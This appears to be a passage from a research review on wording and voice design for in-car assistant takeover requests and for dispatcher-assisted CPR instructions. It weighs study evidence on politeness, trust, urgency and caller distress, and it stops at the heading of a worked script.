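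Drivers refused very few takeover requests in the simulator study by Taylor and colleagues, so wording may have little effect on whether people comply with them. Wording is more likely to affect how quickly drivers respond, how much they understand and whether they keep the assistant switched on. Annoyance matters even when compliance is high, because the assistant can't help drivers who have muted it.

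Getting more people to follow optional advice is good only if the advice is right. If a polite assistant persuades more drivers to take a wrong turn, it does more harm.

### Courtesy and unearned trust

Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller showed in 2004 that an unreliable machine's manners can strongly affect how people use it. *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021) describes their experiment. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, worked in a flight simulator with an automated assistant that helped them diagnose engine faults. The assistant was either 60% or 80% reliable, and it was courteous in some conditions and rude in others.

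People performed better with the courteous assistant than with the rude one, and trusted it more. They did nearly as well with the courteous assistant when it was 60% reliable as with the rude one when it was 80% reliable.

Some of this benefit was probably real. Etiquette in this research means more than saying "please". The rude assistant interrupted and hurried people, which could disrupt anyone's thinking. Miller had complained in 2000 that many "intelligent" interfaces behaved like small children, interrupting people's work to show off what they could do. Removing these interruptions should help people even if the advice is no better.

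People trusted the courteous assistant more than the rude one, even though it was no more reliable at the same setting. In a 2009 experiment, Randall Spain and Poornima Madhavan found that people also judged a polite system to be more reliable than a neutral or rude one, although all three were equally reliable.

Suppose an assistant gives drivers 100 pieces of advice, of which 60 are right, and the drivers cannot tell which ones. If they accept 70% of the advice when it is worded plainly, they act on 42 right pieces and 28 wrong ones. If polite wording raises acceptance to 85%, they act on 51 right pieces and 34 wrong ones. Politeness would then increase compliance without helping drivers tell right advice from wrong. Their trust would be better calibrated if they accepted more of the right advice without also accepting more of the wrong.

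Rudeness does not solve the problem. Guyton gave 208 students a computer task, either dispatching taxis or choosing targets in a battlefield simulation, with on-screen automation that had good or bad manners. Bad manners improved performance in some conditions but also raised workload. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), a paper on the same design, reports that bad manners can increase reliance on the automation and also automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Performance improved when the automation recommended decisions and was 80% reliable, so relying on it usually helped.

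One of Guyton's findings suggests a reason. On one trust question, people reported more confidence that they could do the task without the machine when it had good manners. The 2024 paper also reports that bad manners lowered self-confidence. People may follow bad advice from a courteous machine because they trust it too much, and from a rude one because they trust themselves too little.

Taylor and colleagues warn that reasons can add to the problem, so it helps if the driver can check them. "The sign ahead shows the next exit closed" gives the driver something to look at, unlike "Leave here, because the next exit is closed". An assistant that is unsure of a fact should also say so briefly, as in "I may have the wrong address. Is it Fifteenth Street?" This differs from a tentative instruction such as "perhaps you should turn right", which leaves the driver unsure what to do.

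### Evidence from language models

Very few experiments have tested how polite a language model should be when it asks a driver to do something. Most recent work is about how polite users are to models. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) studies how users' politeness affects the quality of a model's answers, and the language-model experiments it reviews mostly concern how politely people treat models. In one of these, 25 people used ChatGPT by both voice and text, and they were more polite to it and rated it as more conscious when speaking. If speech makes a model seem more like a person, the model's own politeness may matter more too, but that experiment did not vary it.

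*No Universal Courtesy* also describes research in which voice assistants graciously corrected their users. The users became more polite, but those who felt morally judged sometimes resisted. Remarks about someone's driving could provoke similar resistance because they threaten positive face. "The limit here is 50" gives the driver the necessary fact without commenting on their behaviour.

The closest test of how a language model's manner affects trust used text chat. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared agents that either praised the user or kept a neutral tone, and either adapted to the user's opinions or kept a balanced view. Adapting to the user's opinions raised trust when the agent was neutral, but when the agent also praised the user, it seemed less genuine and lowered trust. More friendliness therefore does not always bring more trust, although this result comes from conversations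 about opinions and may not apply to instructions such as telling a driver to take the wheel.

A literal translation of "Could you take over, please?" may not sound equally polite or equally urgent in every language an assistant supports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can score well on a Western test of politeness and still behave inappropriately elsewhere. Native speakers need to judge each version, preferably while driving in a simulator.

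A language model words each message anew. If its instructions tell it to be warm and courteous, it may soften urgent requests as well as restaurant suggestions. It is safest to write takeover requests and other urgent messages in advance, test them, and have the car play them exactly as written. The model can then word the optional suggestions, where courtesy helps most and a few extra words do little harm.

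Developers should include deliberate errors when they test those suggestions. If drivers accept more wrong advice from the polite version than from the plain one, the politeness is making them trust the assistant more than they should, even if satisfaction scores have improved.

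## Choosing the voice: speed, tone, gender and accent

After choosing the words of a message, a carmaker has to choose the voice's speed, pitch, loudness, emotional tone, gender and accent. These choices affect how urgent, clear and pleasant the message sounds, and improving one of these qualities often makes another worse.

The main driving experiments used scripted messages that a person had recorded. Most tests of synthetic voices asked people only to listen.

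### How 2,669 people rated takeover requests

Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017) made the broadest comparison in *Analyzing crowdsourced ratings of speech-based take-over requests for automated driving*. They recruited paid listeners through a crowdsourcing website and, after discarding unreliable answers, had ratings from 2,669 people in 95 countries. Each person heard 10 takeover requests, chosen at random from 140 recordings, and rated on a five-point scale how urgent, commanding, pleasant and easy to understand each one was.

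Six synthetic voices said "Take over, please" at nine speeds, with and without the noise of a moving car. Four were an American man ("Will"), an American woman ("Karen"), a British man and a woman with an Indian accent ("Deepa"). The other two were versions of Will, one happy and one shouting from a distance. Will and Karen also said 13 other phrases at normal speed, and repeated the original phrase over louder noise.

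Of the 14 phrases, "Take over immediately" and "Danger: take over" sounded the most urgent, and "Could you please take over?" sounded the least urgent. "Take over now" was the most commanding (4.40 out of 5), and "Take over, please" was the most pleasant (4.06). More commanding phrases tended to sound more urgent (correlation 0.92), and more pleasant ones tended to sound less urgent (−0.72). Pleasantness accounts for only about half of the variation in urgency (0.72 squared is about 0.52), so a designer may be able to find a phrase that sounds urgent without being especially unpleasant.

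These are the opinions of people who were sitting at computers, not driving, and Bazilinskyy and de Winter did not measure how quickly anyone reacted. They also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so an isolated small difference could be due to chance. Fellow researchers told them that drivers could confuse "take over" with "overtake". A phrase such as "take the wheel" would avoid this, but it was not among the 14.

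### Speed

Faster speech sounded more urgent and more commanding from every speaker, which agrees with earlier studies. Voices sounded most pleasant at a moderate speed, but that speed differed between speakers, and one speaker, Karen, sounded most pleasant when she spoke slowly.

The fastest recordings lasted 76% as long as the normal ones, and the slowest lasted 151% as long. At normal speed, Will took 1.67 seconds to say "Take over, please", so the fastest version saved 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 11 metres. For a message this short, speed matters more for how urgent the voice sounds than for the time it saves.

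Speeding up the voice saves more time on longer messages, but also makes them harder to follow. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which very fast and very slow speech both made listening harder. Fast speech leaves less time to work out the words, and slow speech makes the listener remember the start of a sentence for longer.

### Pitch and loudness

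People who speak urgently tend to raise their pitch, volume and speed together, which makes it hard to tell which change matters. Bazilinskyy and de Winter did not vary pitch or loudness separately. Rabin and colleagues cite a 1979 study that linked fast, high-pitched speech with persuasiveness but also with irritability, so raising the pitch may make a voice less pleasant.

How clear a voice is depends mainly on how loud it is compared with the noise around it. Mild car noise made little difference to most of the recordings, but louder noise made them harder to understand. The distant shout was by far the quietest recording and the hardest to understand (3.27 out of 5).

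Yet the shout was rated the most urgent of the six voices, averaging 3.34 against 2.95 for Will's ordinary voice, even though it was also the slowest at the normal setting. People apparently recognise shouting even when it is faint. It was the least pleasant voice too (2.44). The car should therefore adjust the volume so the driver can hear the words over the noise, and convey urgency through wording and delivery.

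### Emotional tone

Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) studied tone in *Building Trust Through Voice*. They reported that Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri offered several voices at the time but little variety of tone. In their online study, 335 people imagined checking product reviews with a voice assistant, and each heard one type of synthetic voice. People found positive and neutral tones more attractive than sad or frustrated ones, and they trusted the assistant more when they found its voice attractive. A positive tone did no better than a neutral one, and some people preferred the neutral tone because it sounded factual.

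The positive voices read only good reviews and the negative voices read only bad ones, so differences in how people responded to the two tones may come from the reviews themselves. Comparing tones within the bad reviews is fairer, and people preferred the neutral tone to the negative one there and trusted it more. As with polite wording, a designer should check whether an attractive voice also leads people to accept more wrong advice.

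### Matching the voice to the driver's mood

The best tone may depend on how the driver feels. In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005) showed 40 adults either happy film and television clips or sad and disturbing ones. Each person then drove for about 15 minutes in a PlayStation 2 game with a steering wheel and pedals, while a recorded female voice made 36 remarks, such as asking what the driver thought of the car's performance. Everyone heard the same words, but the voice was energetic and happy for half of each group and subdued and sad for the other half.

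Drivers had less than half as many accidents, on average, when the voice matched their mood, though the paper shows the averages only in a chart. Drivers with a matching voice also talked to it more, but the extra conversation did not cancel out the benefit. They tended to honk faster when responding to a horn, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The accident result also calls for caution, because each combination of mood and voice had only about ten people and the difference is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The crashes also happened in a video game, where they had no real consequences.

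The experiment also had no neutral voice, so it cannot show whether matching helped the drivers or mismatching harmed them. If mismatching caused the harm, a calm, neutral voice might be nearly as safe as a matching one, and the car would not need to detect the driver's mood. If a car matched its voice to the wrong mood, it would create the mismatch that went badly in the experiment. Jonsson and colleagues also warn that a voice that changes mood too quickly would add to cognitive load and disturb the driver.

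A later simulator study, *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies*, made 30 people sad and 30 angry. It compared coloured lighting, a visual notification, a voice assistant and an empathic assistant as ways of influencing them, and the results favoured an emotional voice assistant. This supports using speech to improve a driver's mood, but the study did not compare matching with mismatching tones, so it does not replicate the accident result.

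Matching a driver's mood can conflict with restoring their emotional balance, which *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (Braun, Weber and Alt, 2021), a review of the field, describes as the goal. A gloomy voice might match a sad driver's mood but also prolong it. An assistant could acknowledge the feeling in its words and keep a calm tone, though that combination needs its own test.

### Gender

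Bazilinskyy and de Winter review earlier research that found no consistent difference in how urgent men's and women's voices sound. People in some studies found women's voices more pleasant, and navigation devices use them more often. Pias and colleagues found that the voice's gender had no significant effect on trust.

In the takeover ratings, the effect of the voice's gender depended on the phrase. Three versions with "please" sounded more urgent in the female voice, Karen, while "Take over now" sounded more urgent in the male voice, Will. Male and female listeners mostly agreed about how pleasant the voices were.

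Karen was also easier to understand than Will in noise, although earlier research in aircraft cockpits had favoured male voices. But the study compared only one voice of each gender, and Karen's original recording was about a third louder on average than Will's. That difference could explain the result, so this finding is not a good reason to prefer women's voices in noisy cars.

Some drivers nevertheless have strong preferences. In Boing Boing's *A Morose and Downbeat Woman is My Co-Pilot* (2010), Nass recounts that German drivers would not take directions from a female voice in BMW's cars, and that BMW recalled the product and switched to a male "co-pilot". This is an anecdote, and drivers' attitudes may have changed since. Synthetic voices make it easy to let drivers choose, and the evidence on urgency and clarity gives no reason not to.

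### Accent

The effect of accent was clearest for Deepa, the speaker with the Indian accent. Listeners in India rated her 4.20 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.23 in the United States and 3.41 in Venezuela.

Deepa also spoke about a fifth faster than the other speakers at the normal setting, which may have made her harder for everyone to follow and less pleasant (2.77). Everyone heard the same recordings, so speed cannot explain why Indian listeners understood her better than other listeners did. Familiarity with her accent probably helped them, although Bazilinskyy and de Winter note that earlier studies did not consistently find that people understand their own accent better.

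A carmaker should therefore offer accents that are familiar in each market and test urgent messages with local drivers in realistic noise. It should not choose the accent from the car's location alone, because the driver may have moved there recently. Understanding the driver's own accent is a separate problem for the assistant.

### Whether drivers respond faster to an urgent voice

An urgent voice is useful only if it changes what drivers do. In *Effects of Modality, Urgency and Situation on Responses to Multimodal Warnings* (Politis, 2016), 21 people played a memory game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. About every 30 seconds, the car handed them control with one of three messages. An actor had recorded the first as if a loved one were in danger, the second as if in a friendly conversation and the third in a flat voice.

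| Message | Length | Average pitch | Peak loudness | Driver's task | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger! Collision imminent. You have control!" | 2.7 s | 371 Hz | 0 dB | Brake | 2.15 s |
| "Warning! GPS signal weak. Want to take over?" | 3.8 s | 309 Hz | −11 dB | Press a button | 3.41 s |
| "Notice! Toll ahead, 5 pounds. Want to take over?" | 4.7 s | 212 Hz | −18.5 dB | Press a button | 3.45 s |

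Drivers responded about 1.3 seconds faster to the most urgent message. At 100 km/h, a car covers 36 metres in that time. But the voice can't explain the whole difference. The urgent message also used different words and required a different action, and it came as the car in front braked, which gave drivers another reason to hurry. The averages also include versions of each message that used only text or vibration, with no sound.

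The two less urgent messages make a fairer comparison because drivers had to press the same button for both. The "Warning!" message was much louder and higher-pitched than the "Notice!" message, and people rated it more urgent, yet drivers responded to it only 0.04 seconds faster. This suggests that the emergency and the braking task explain much of the 1.3 seconds. But Politis had told people to respond to every message as fast as they could, so an urgent voice might matter more when drivers can choose when to act.

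Drivers also responded correctly less often to the urgent message (83% of the time) than to the least urgent one (89%). They wandered more in the lane after the urgent message, perhaps because they had just braked. Response time alone is therefore not enough to judge an urgent voice.

The choice of voice cannot make up for a warning that comes too late. Bazilinskyy and de Winter cite an experiment by Mok and colleagues in which the message "Emergency, automation off" came two seconds before a lane closure. Half of the drivers veered off the road.

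### Speech and warning tones

A car can also use a simple warning sound. In another of Politis's experiments, drivers braked about as fast for tones, lights and vibrations as for warnings that used words. But *Using Multimodal Displays to Signify Critical Handovers of Control to Distracted Autonomous Car Drivers* (Politis, Brewster and Pollick, 2017) found that drivers responded faster to wordless warnings, taking 1.11 seconds on average compared with 1.42 seconds for those with words. Most of that gap came from text on the simulator's screen, which drivers often failed to notice while they were looking at a tablet.

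When a warning included sound, drivers in that study braked after about one second, evidently without waiting for the 2.7-second spoken message to end. They had heard the message many times and always had to brake, so the first word was enough. A driver who hears such a message once a year may need to hear more of it.

Speech is more useful when the driver has time and needs to know what is happening. Forster, Naujoks and colleagues tested 17 people in a simulator for *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*. The participants read a magazine while the car drove itself at 130 km/h towards a stretch with confusing lane markings, 20 seconds ahead. On one drive they heard two short tones and saw a message on the display. On the other, a recorded woman's voice also said in German, "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon."

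| Average time from the first warning | Tones only | Tones and speech |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the road | 1.29 s | 1.42 s |
| At least one hand on the wheel | 7.84 s | 5.66 s |
| Magazine down, both hands free | 9.12 s | 6.13 s |
| Automation switched off | 9.86 s | 8.26 s |

The differences in the second and third rows are statistically significant. The tones seem to have drawn people's eyes to the road equally well in both conditions, and the speech then helped them understand that they had to take over. Sixteen of the 17 people preferred to have speech, and the other worried that it would become annoying if it came too often.

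The advantage of speech came entirely from people who had the tones alone on their first drive. Those who heard speech first did about equally well without it on their second. Forster and colleagues think they had already learned what the display meant. Practice could produce the same pattern, since it would add to the benefit of speech for people who heard it second and cancel the benefit for people who heard it first. Either way, speech probably helps most during a driver's first few takeovers.

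### When a polite voice slows down

People tend to speak more slowly when they want to be polite. Rabin and colleagues tested whether commercial AI voices do the same. They had 11 Google voices and 11 OpenAI voices read the same 105-word introduction to a questionnaire, ten times "in a casual and informal manner" and ten times "in a polite and formal manner". All 22 voices were slower on average in the polite readings. The difference was statistically significant for every Google voice and eight of the OpenAI voices.

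| Average over 11 voices | Casual reading | Polite reading | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 36.3 s (173 words a minute) | 45.7 s (138 words a minute) | 26% |
| OpenAI | 32.9 s (191 words a minute) | 35.5 s (178 words a minute) | 8% |

The effect varied widely by voice. Google's "Charon" took 48% longer when it was polite than when it was casual, while OpenAI's "Onyx" took 3% longer. The study had no neutral reading for comparison, so some of the gap may come from the voices speeding up when casual. The instructions also combined politeness with formality. The text was a friendly introduction, so an urgent message might produce a different result.

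Still, the finding suggests that instructing the assistant to be polite at all times could slow its voice as well as soften its words, which would conflict with the need for takeover requests to sound urgent.

The request "You need to take over because fog has blocked the sensors" lasts 4.4 seconds at 150 words a minute. Slowing the speech so that it lasts 26% longer adds 1.1 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 31 metres. An 8% increase adds only 0.3 seconds, or 9 metres. The delay is smaller for a shorter request, but slow delivery will still tend to make it sound less urgent.

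The voices were also inconsistent. One Google voice averaged 48 seconds for the polite reading, with a standard deviation of nearly six seconds across ten attempts. For urgent messages, a developer should therefore finalize and test the recording as well as the words.

### One assistant with three voices

Suppose a Level 3 car has an assistant that suggests charging stops, gives early notice of takeovers and warns of immediate danger. The same speaker could deliver all three kinds of message with the following settings:

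| Setting | Routine | Cautionary | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | "There's a charging station in twelve minutes. Would you like to stop?" | "Unclear lane ahead. Please take over soon." | "Danger: take over." |
| Opening sound | None | Two short tones | Three quick tones |
| Speed | Normal | Normal | 15% less speaking time |
| Loudness | Clear above the road noise | Clear above the road noise | Slightly louder |
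| Pitch | Natural | Natural | Slightly higher |
| Emotional tone | Friendly or neutral | Neutral | Urgent |
| Gender and accent | Driver's choice | Driver's choice | Driver's choice |

The cautionary message has the best support, because Forster and colleagues tested nearly the same words and tones on people who had to take over driving. Only ratings support the urgent wording and speed. "Danger: take over" was rated among the most urgent phrases, and a 15% cut in speaking time is well within the range that Bazilinskyy and de Winter tested. Ratings also support the urgent emotional tone, but Politis's results do not show that the tone alone makes drivers respond faster.

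Forster and colleagues played three quick tones before their most urgent display but did not compare them with other sounds. The tones last half a second and the spoken message about one second, so a car at 100 km/h would travel about 42 metres during the whole 1.5-second warning. The evidence for offering a familiar accent is reasonable. The extra loudness and higher pitch are guesses based on how alarmed people sound. The friendly tone for routine messages is also a guess, since a neutral one did equally well in the study by Pias and colleagues.

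The assistant should rarely use the urgent voice. Forster and colleagues cite research in which false alarms made drivers less likely to comply with urgent warnings, and in which less urgent warnings prevented that drop in compliance. If it is unclear whether there is a problem and there are 20 seconds to spare, the assistant should use the cautionary voice first and save "Danger" for when the driver has to act at once.

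Before release, the carmaker should test the urgent message in a simulator with drivers who are not expecting it, changing one setting at a time. It should record how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel, how they brake and steer, and whether they understood the words. If a higher pitch or an alarmed tone makes people swerve without helping them respond sooner, the plainer recording is safer.

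## Giving instructions to a frightened caller

When a person's heart stops, the caller is often the only one who can keep blood moving to the brain until an ambulance arrives. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the chance of survival falls by 10% for every minute without CPR. Dispatcher-assisted CPR is also the best-measured case of speech style changing what people do, because researchers can compare the recorded words with whether the caller then started chest compressions.

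The speakers in this research are human call-takers, except in one experiment that used recorded instructions. None of the results comes from a language model. Callers might respond differently to "we're going to do CPR" when they know the speaker has no body.

### The words that introduce CPR

In *'We're going to do CPR'*, Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018) compared the words dispatchers used to introduce CPR in 424 emergency calls. In each call, the dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest, the caller was with the patient, and paramedics later confirmed the arrest and attempted resuscitation.

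| What the wording expresses | Example | Callers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The future | "We are going to do CPR" | 97% |
| Obligation | "We need to do CPR" | 84% |
| Willingness | "Do you want to do CPR?" | 43% |

The most successful wording is an announcement, milder than an order. It presents the decision as already made and the dispatcher as sharing the work, whereas the question leaves the decision to a frightened caller. The comparison does not show whether a bare command such as "Start CPR now" would do better or worse.

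Callers first declined to do CPR in 66 calls, and in 25 of those (38%) the dispatcher persuaded them by trying several times. A caller who agrees may still be unable to get the patient onto the floor. CPR took place in 85% of all the calls.

### Why the wording may not explain the whole gap

The wording was not randomly assigned. A call-taker may switch to "do you want to?" out of tact because the caller already sounds reluctant.

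Suppose, as a made-up example, that wording has no effect, and that 97% of ready callers agree whatever they hear, compared with 30% of hesitant ones. If call-takers say "we are going to" only to ready callers, 97% will agree. If four out of five callers they ask "do you want to?" are hesitant, about 43% will agree (0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 30%). The difference is 54 points, the same as the published gap. Real call-takers are unlikely to sort callers so neatly, but some of the published gap could easily arise this way.

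Dispatchers seem to adapt to the caller's emotional state. Tuffley, Folke and colleagues (2023), in *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state*, studied 655 calls in the Copenhagen region. Dispatchers gave continuing encouragement to 62% of emotionally stressed callers and 54% of the others. They were also assertive ("We need to start CPR") with 75% of stressed callers and 67% of the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

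Training every call-taker in a new style avoids part of the problem, because the style no longer depends on the caller. *Dispatchers trained in persuasive communication techniques improved the effectiveness of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 640 cases before an eight-hour course in Taichung, Taiwan, with 580 afterwards. The time to the first compression fell from 168 to 151 seconds. The share of patients whose heartbeat returned rose from 20.9% to 31.0%, and the share with a good neurological outcome rose from 2.8% to 5.3%.

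Those are large gains for 17 seconds. At 10% a minute, saving 17 seconds would improve the chance of survival by about 3%, but the share of patients whose heartbeat returned grew by almost half. More callers may have done CPR after the course, or done it better. The patients may also have differed, since the first period ran from May to September and the second from November to March.

A service still has good reason to use "we're going to do CPR." The statement takes no longer to say than the question, so the service loses little even if the true effect is small.

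### The tense of the opening question

Small changes in wording may matter earlier in the call too. Under the Medical Priority Dispatch System, a widely used protocol, the call-taker is supposed to say, "Okay, tell me exactly what happened." In 188 cardiac arrest calls that Australian researchers analyzed in a 2017 paper, some call-takers said "what's happened" instead.

When call-takers asked "what's happened" instead of "what happened", the odds that callers gave a brief report, such as "my husband's collapsed and he isn't breathing", were about four times as high (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 8.28). Callers asked "what happened" were more likely to tell the story from the beginning. Reports lasted 9 seconds and stories 18. Call-takers dispatched an ambulance after 50 seconds when they heard a report and 58 when they heard a story.

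The eight-second difference is between reports and stories, not between the two tenses. Some callers will give a report and others will tell a story whichever tense the question uses, so changing the tense would save less than eight seconds on average.

Reluctance is a less likely explanation here than in the CPR study, because the call-taker asks this question before hearing what is wrong. But an obvious collapse may make it easier for the caller to give a short report and may also lead the call-taker to send help sooner. The effect depends on a feature of English grammar, so a translated script would need its own test.

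### Whether distress prevents CPR

Distress does not usually stop people from giving CPR. Tuffley's team classed 211 of the 655 Danish callers as emotionally stressed. Many of them were crying, and 38% were screaming. Compressions began in 77% of their calls, compared with 74% of the others, even though a third of the calmer callers were healthcare professionals. The estimate is imprecise, so the true difference could be sizeable in either direction.

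Stressed callers may take longer to start chest compressions. They gave the first compression after a median of 164 seconds, compared with 146 for other callers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dispatchers began giving instructions slightly earlier to stressed callers (112 seconds compared with 119), so any delay probably arose after the instructions began. Stressed callers were also more often alone and more often unable to move the patient.

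Extreme distress may be different. Farquharson and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Chien and colleagues in which the 8% of callers who were hysterical were significantly less likely to perform CPR. But Tuffley and colleagues point out that, in the same study, dispatchers recognized the cardiac arrest sooner and the first compression came sooner with the most distressed callers. Dispatchers may have inferred from the callers' alarm how serious the situation was. According to the review *Features of Emergency Medical System calls that facilitate or inhibit Emergency Medical Dispatcher recognition*, a calm caller can falsely reassure the dispatcher.

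Farquharson's team looked more closely at where the time goes in 200 randomly chosen Scottish calls in which call-handlers gave CPR instructions. They timed laying the patient flat and starting compressions separately. Callers performed CPR in 94% of the calls. The table gives median times from the instruction to the action, with and without each difficulty.

| Difficulty | Laying the patient flat, with / without | Starting compressions, with / without |
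|---|---|---|
| Caller upset | 65 s / 34 s | No significant difference |
| Caller angry | No significant difference | 100 s / 50 s |
| Fear of doing harm | 92 s / 36 s | 110 s / 51 s |
| Belief that it is too late | 66 s / 39 s | No significant difference |
| Not knowing how to do CPR | No significant difference | 127 s / 49 s |
| Physical difficulty | 93 s / 23 s | 53 s / 49 s |

Physical difficulties, such as a heavy patient wedged between furniture, delayed the first step more than being upset did. Tone of voice can't solve these problems, but a call-taker can suggest how to move the patient or ask who else is nearby. The researchers tested 25 possible barriers for each of the two actions, so two or three of the significant results could be due to chance. Cause and effect are also unclear, because being unable to move a dying husband is itself upsetting.

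A few callers are unable to follow instructions for a while. In *All sorts of colours of emotions*, Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 call-handlers from across the United Kingdom. One described counting out compressions to a caller who was screaming and might not have had the phone to her ear. Several found children easier to instruct, apparently because children follow directions without questioning them.

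### Reassurance that leads to action

In the interview study *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, a call-taker described reminding callers that "we're doing this together" and promising to tell them what to do. Call-takers also thought that starting CPR helped callers by giving them something to concentrate on besides panic. If they are right, a call-taker doesn't have to calm the caller down before giving CPR instructions.

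The Scottish results suggest that reassurance should address the caller's specific worry. For example, "I'll tell you how" addresses not knowing what to do, but not the fear of breaking a rib. Of 66 callers who doubted they were physically able to do what the call-handler asked, 50 still performed CPR, so a call-handler should not treat "I can't" as a refusal. Farquharson and colleagues are working on phrases for specific worries, but it is not yet known whether they speed up CPR.

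Encouragement during compressions has a little experimental support. *Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions* (Dainty, Debaty and colleagues, 2024) reviews a trial in which about 70 people used a metronome while giving CPR to a manikin. Ongoing encouragement improved the speed of their compressions but not the depth.

Encouragement should praise the caller's effort without promising a result. One recent Thai script includes the line "You can save this life—start now!" This may motivate callers, but Tuffley and colleagues put average survival in Europe at 8%, so for most callers who hear it, the patient will die. "You're doing it right" is safer, if the call-taker has some reason to think so.

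### Long sentences and silence

Callers giving CPR may stop compressions to listen. In *Drone delivery of an automated external defibrillator* (Sanfridsson, Sparrevik and colleagues, 2019), eight people aged 73 to 80 gave CPR to a manikin at a Swedish fire station while a drone brought a defibrillator, a device that can restart the heart with a shock. None had trained in CPR for at least 20 years. When the dispatcher explained the drone in long sentences, people stopped compressions to take it in. Short remarks such as "help is on its way" seemed to improve their compressions. This is a useful warning, but the researchers noticed it on video and did not set out to compare sentence lengths.

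A small Austrian experiment from 2014 suggests the same thing. The systematic review *Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation* gives the experiment's results for four groups of eight people.

| Instruction | Average depth | Total time without compressions |
|---|---|---|
| "Push down firmly 5cm" | 43 mm | 60 s |
| The same, repeated every 20 seconds | 32 mm | 134 s |
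| "It is very important to push down the chest firmly 5 cm every time" | 20 mm | 157 s |
| The longer instruction, repeated | 22 mm | 146 s |

Rescuers gave shallower compressions and paused longer when it was said more often or more insistently. With eight people in each group, one or two weak rescuers could change an average a lot, so the exact figures are unreliable.

In a Thai simulation reported in *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* (Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues, 2026), most people stopped compressions whenever the dispatcher briefly stopped talking. A voice assistant that pauses to compose its next sentence could therefore interrupt compressions even if everything it says is correct. Counting aloud fills the silence without giving the caller anything to work out.

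### Telling people how hard to push

Guidelines recommend compressions 5 to 6 cm deep, which is hard to judge on someone else's chest. A British trial, DIRECT, tested three ways of describing the depth. It enrolled 330 adults with no practical CPR training in the previous two years, according to its registration, ISRCTN's *Dispatcher resuscitation terminology study* (2017). Each followed one randomly assigned instruction for two minutes on a manikin.

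Dainty and colleagues give the results. The last column below is an estimate, which assumes that people's average depths followed a bell curve.

| Instruction | Average depth | Estimated share reaching 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| "Hard and fast" | 46.8 mm | 42% |
| "At least 5 cm" | 40.9 mm | 25% |
| "Approximately 5 cm" | 35.4 mm | 15% |

People told to push "hard and fast" pushed 5.9 mm deeper on average (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 10.5) than those told "at least 5 cm", and 11.3 mm deeper (6.7 to 16.0) than those told "approximately 5 cm". They also gave the fastest compressions. This is probably because people can act on "hard" immediately, but when given a number they have to estimate the depth and may hold back. On the same bell-curve assumption, though, about a fifth of the "hard and fast" group would have pushed deeper than 6 cm.

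Because the researchers assigned the wording at random, this trial is better evidence of cause and effect than the study of how dispatchers introduce CPR. But the participants worked on a manikin, so they could not break a patient's ribs and were not trying to save someone they loved. The trial also excluded people who could not kneel and do chest compressions for two minutes, which rules out many of the elderly spouses who make these calls.

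Two other experiments also found that "push as hard as you can" produced deeper chest compressions. In an American trial, compressions were 36.4 mm deep with this instruction and 29.7 mm with "push down firmly 2 inches (5 cm)". In the other experiment, which used a manikin the size of a six-year-old, fewer people given this instruction let the chest rise fully between compressions (53% against 75%).

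Real emergency calls also provide some support. In Singapore, dispatchers replaced "push 100 times a minute 5 cm deep" with "push hard and fast". Across 1,296 calls, the average time to the first compression fell from 239 to 219 seconds. The gap between the instruction and the first compression was 37 seconds with the old wording, 28 with the new and 32 when dispatchers used their own words. Improvising did slightly worse than the short script, which matters for a language model that chooses new wording each time.

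Leaving out a step can help callers start sooner. In a trial with 99 people, those told to undress the manikin first took 109 seconds to begin compressions, compared with 79 for the rest, and their compressions were no better.

In the one experiment with a scripted voice, 109 people in Russia gave CPR to a manikin, guided by either a live dispatcher or a recording. Overall performance was about the same in both groups, and those with the recording started about five seconds sooner (86 seconds against 91). A recording can evidently deliver instructions to a calm volunteer, but it can't respond to a caller who says "he's too heavy" or detect that nobody is doing compressions.

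### A randomised test of a simplified script

Tippayanate's team randomly assigned 42 Thai university students with no CPR training to hear either the 21-step national script from 2013 or a new script of 16 short commands, each for a single action.

| Result | National script | Simplified script |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to recognise the arrest | 74 s | 52 s |
| Median time to first compression | 260 s | 188 s |
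| Mental effort (1 to 9) | 6 | 4 |
| People who reached 5 cm | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| People who pushed at least 100 times a minute | 4 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The differences in recognition time and mental effort were statistically significant, but the 72-second difference in time to the first compression was not (p = 0.217). This is surprising for such a large gap and suggests a larger trial is worth running. People did not perform chest compressions properly with either script.

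The time savings also can't all be attributed to clearer language. The simplified script left out checking the address, which a real call-taker can't skip. In the Scottish calls, call-handlers took a median of 36 seconds to get the location and contact details, longer than the 22-second gain in recognition. The simplified script also dropped safety questions. A fair comparison would keep those steps in both scripts and change only the wording.

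Simpler speech might help most when the caller and call-taker do not share a first language, but the best figures come from a change of protocol, not wording alone. *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* found that when one American service changed its dispatch system, the rate of telephone CPR rose from 28% to 69% among callers with limited English and from 55% to 67% among other callers. The figures for callers with limited English are based on only 61 people.

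### A worked script

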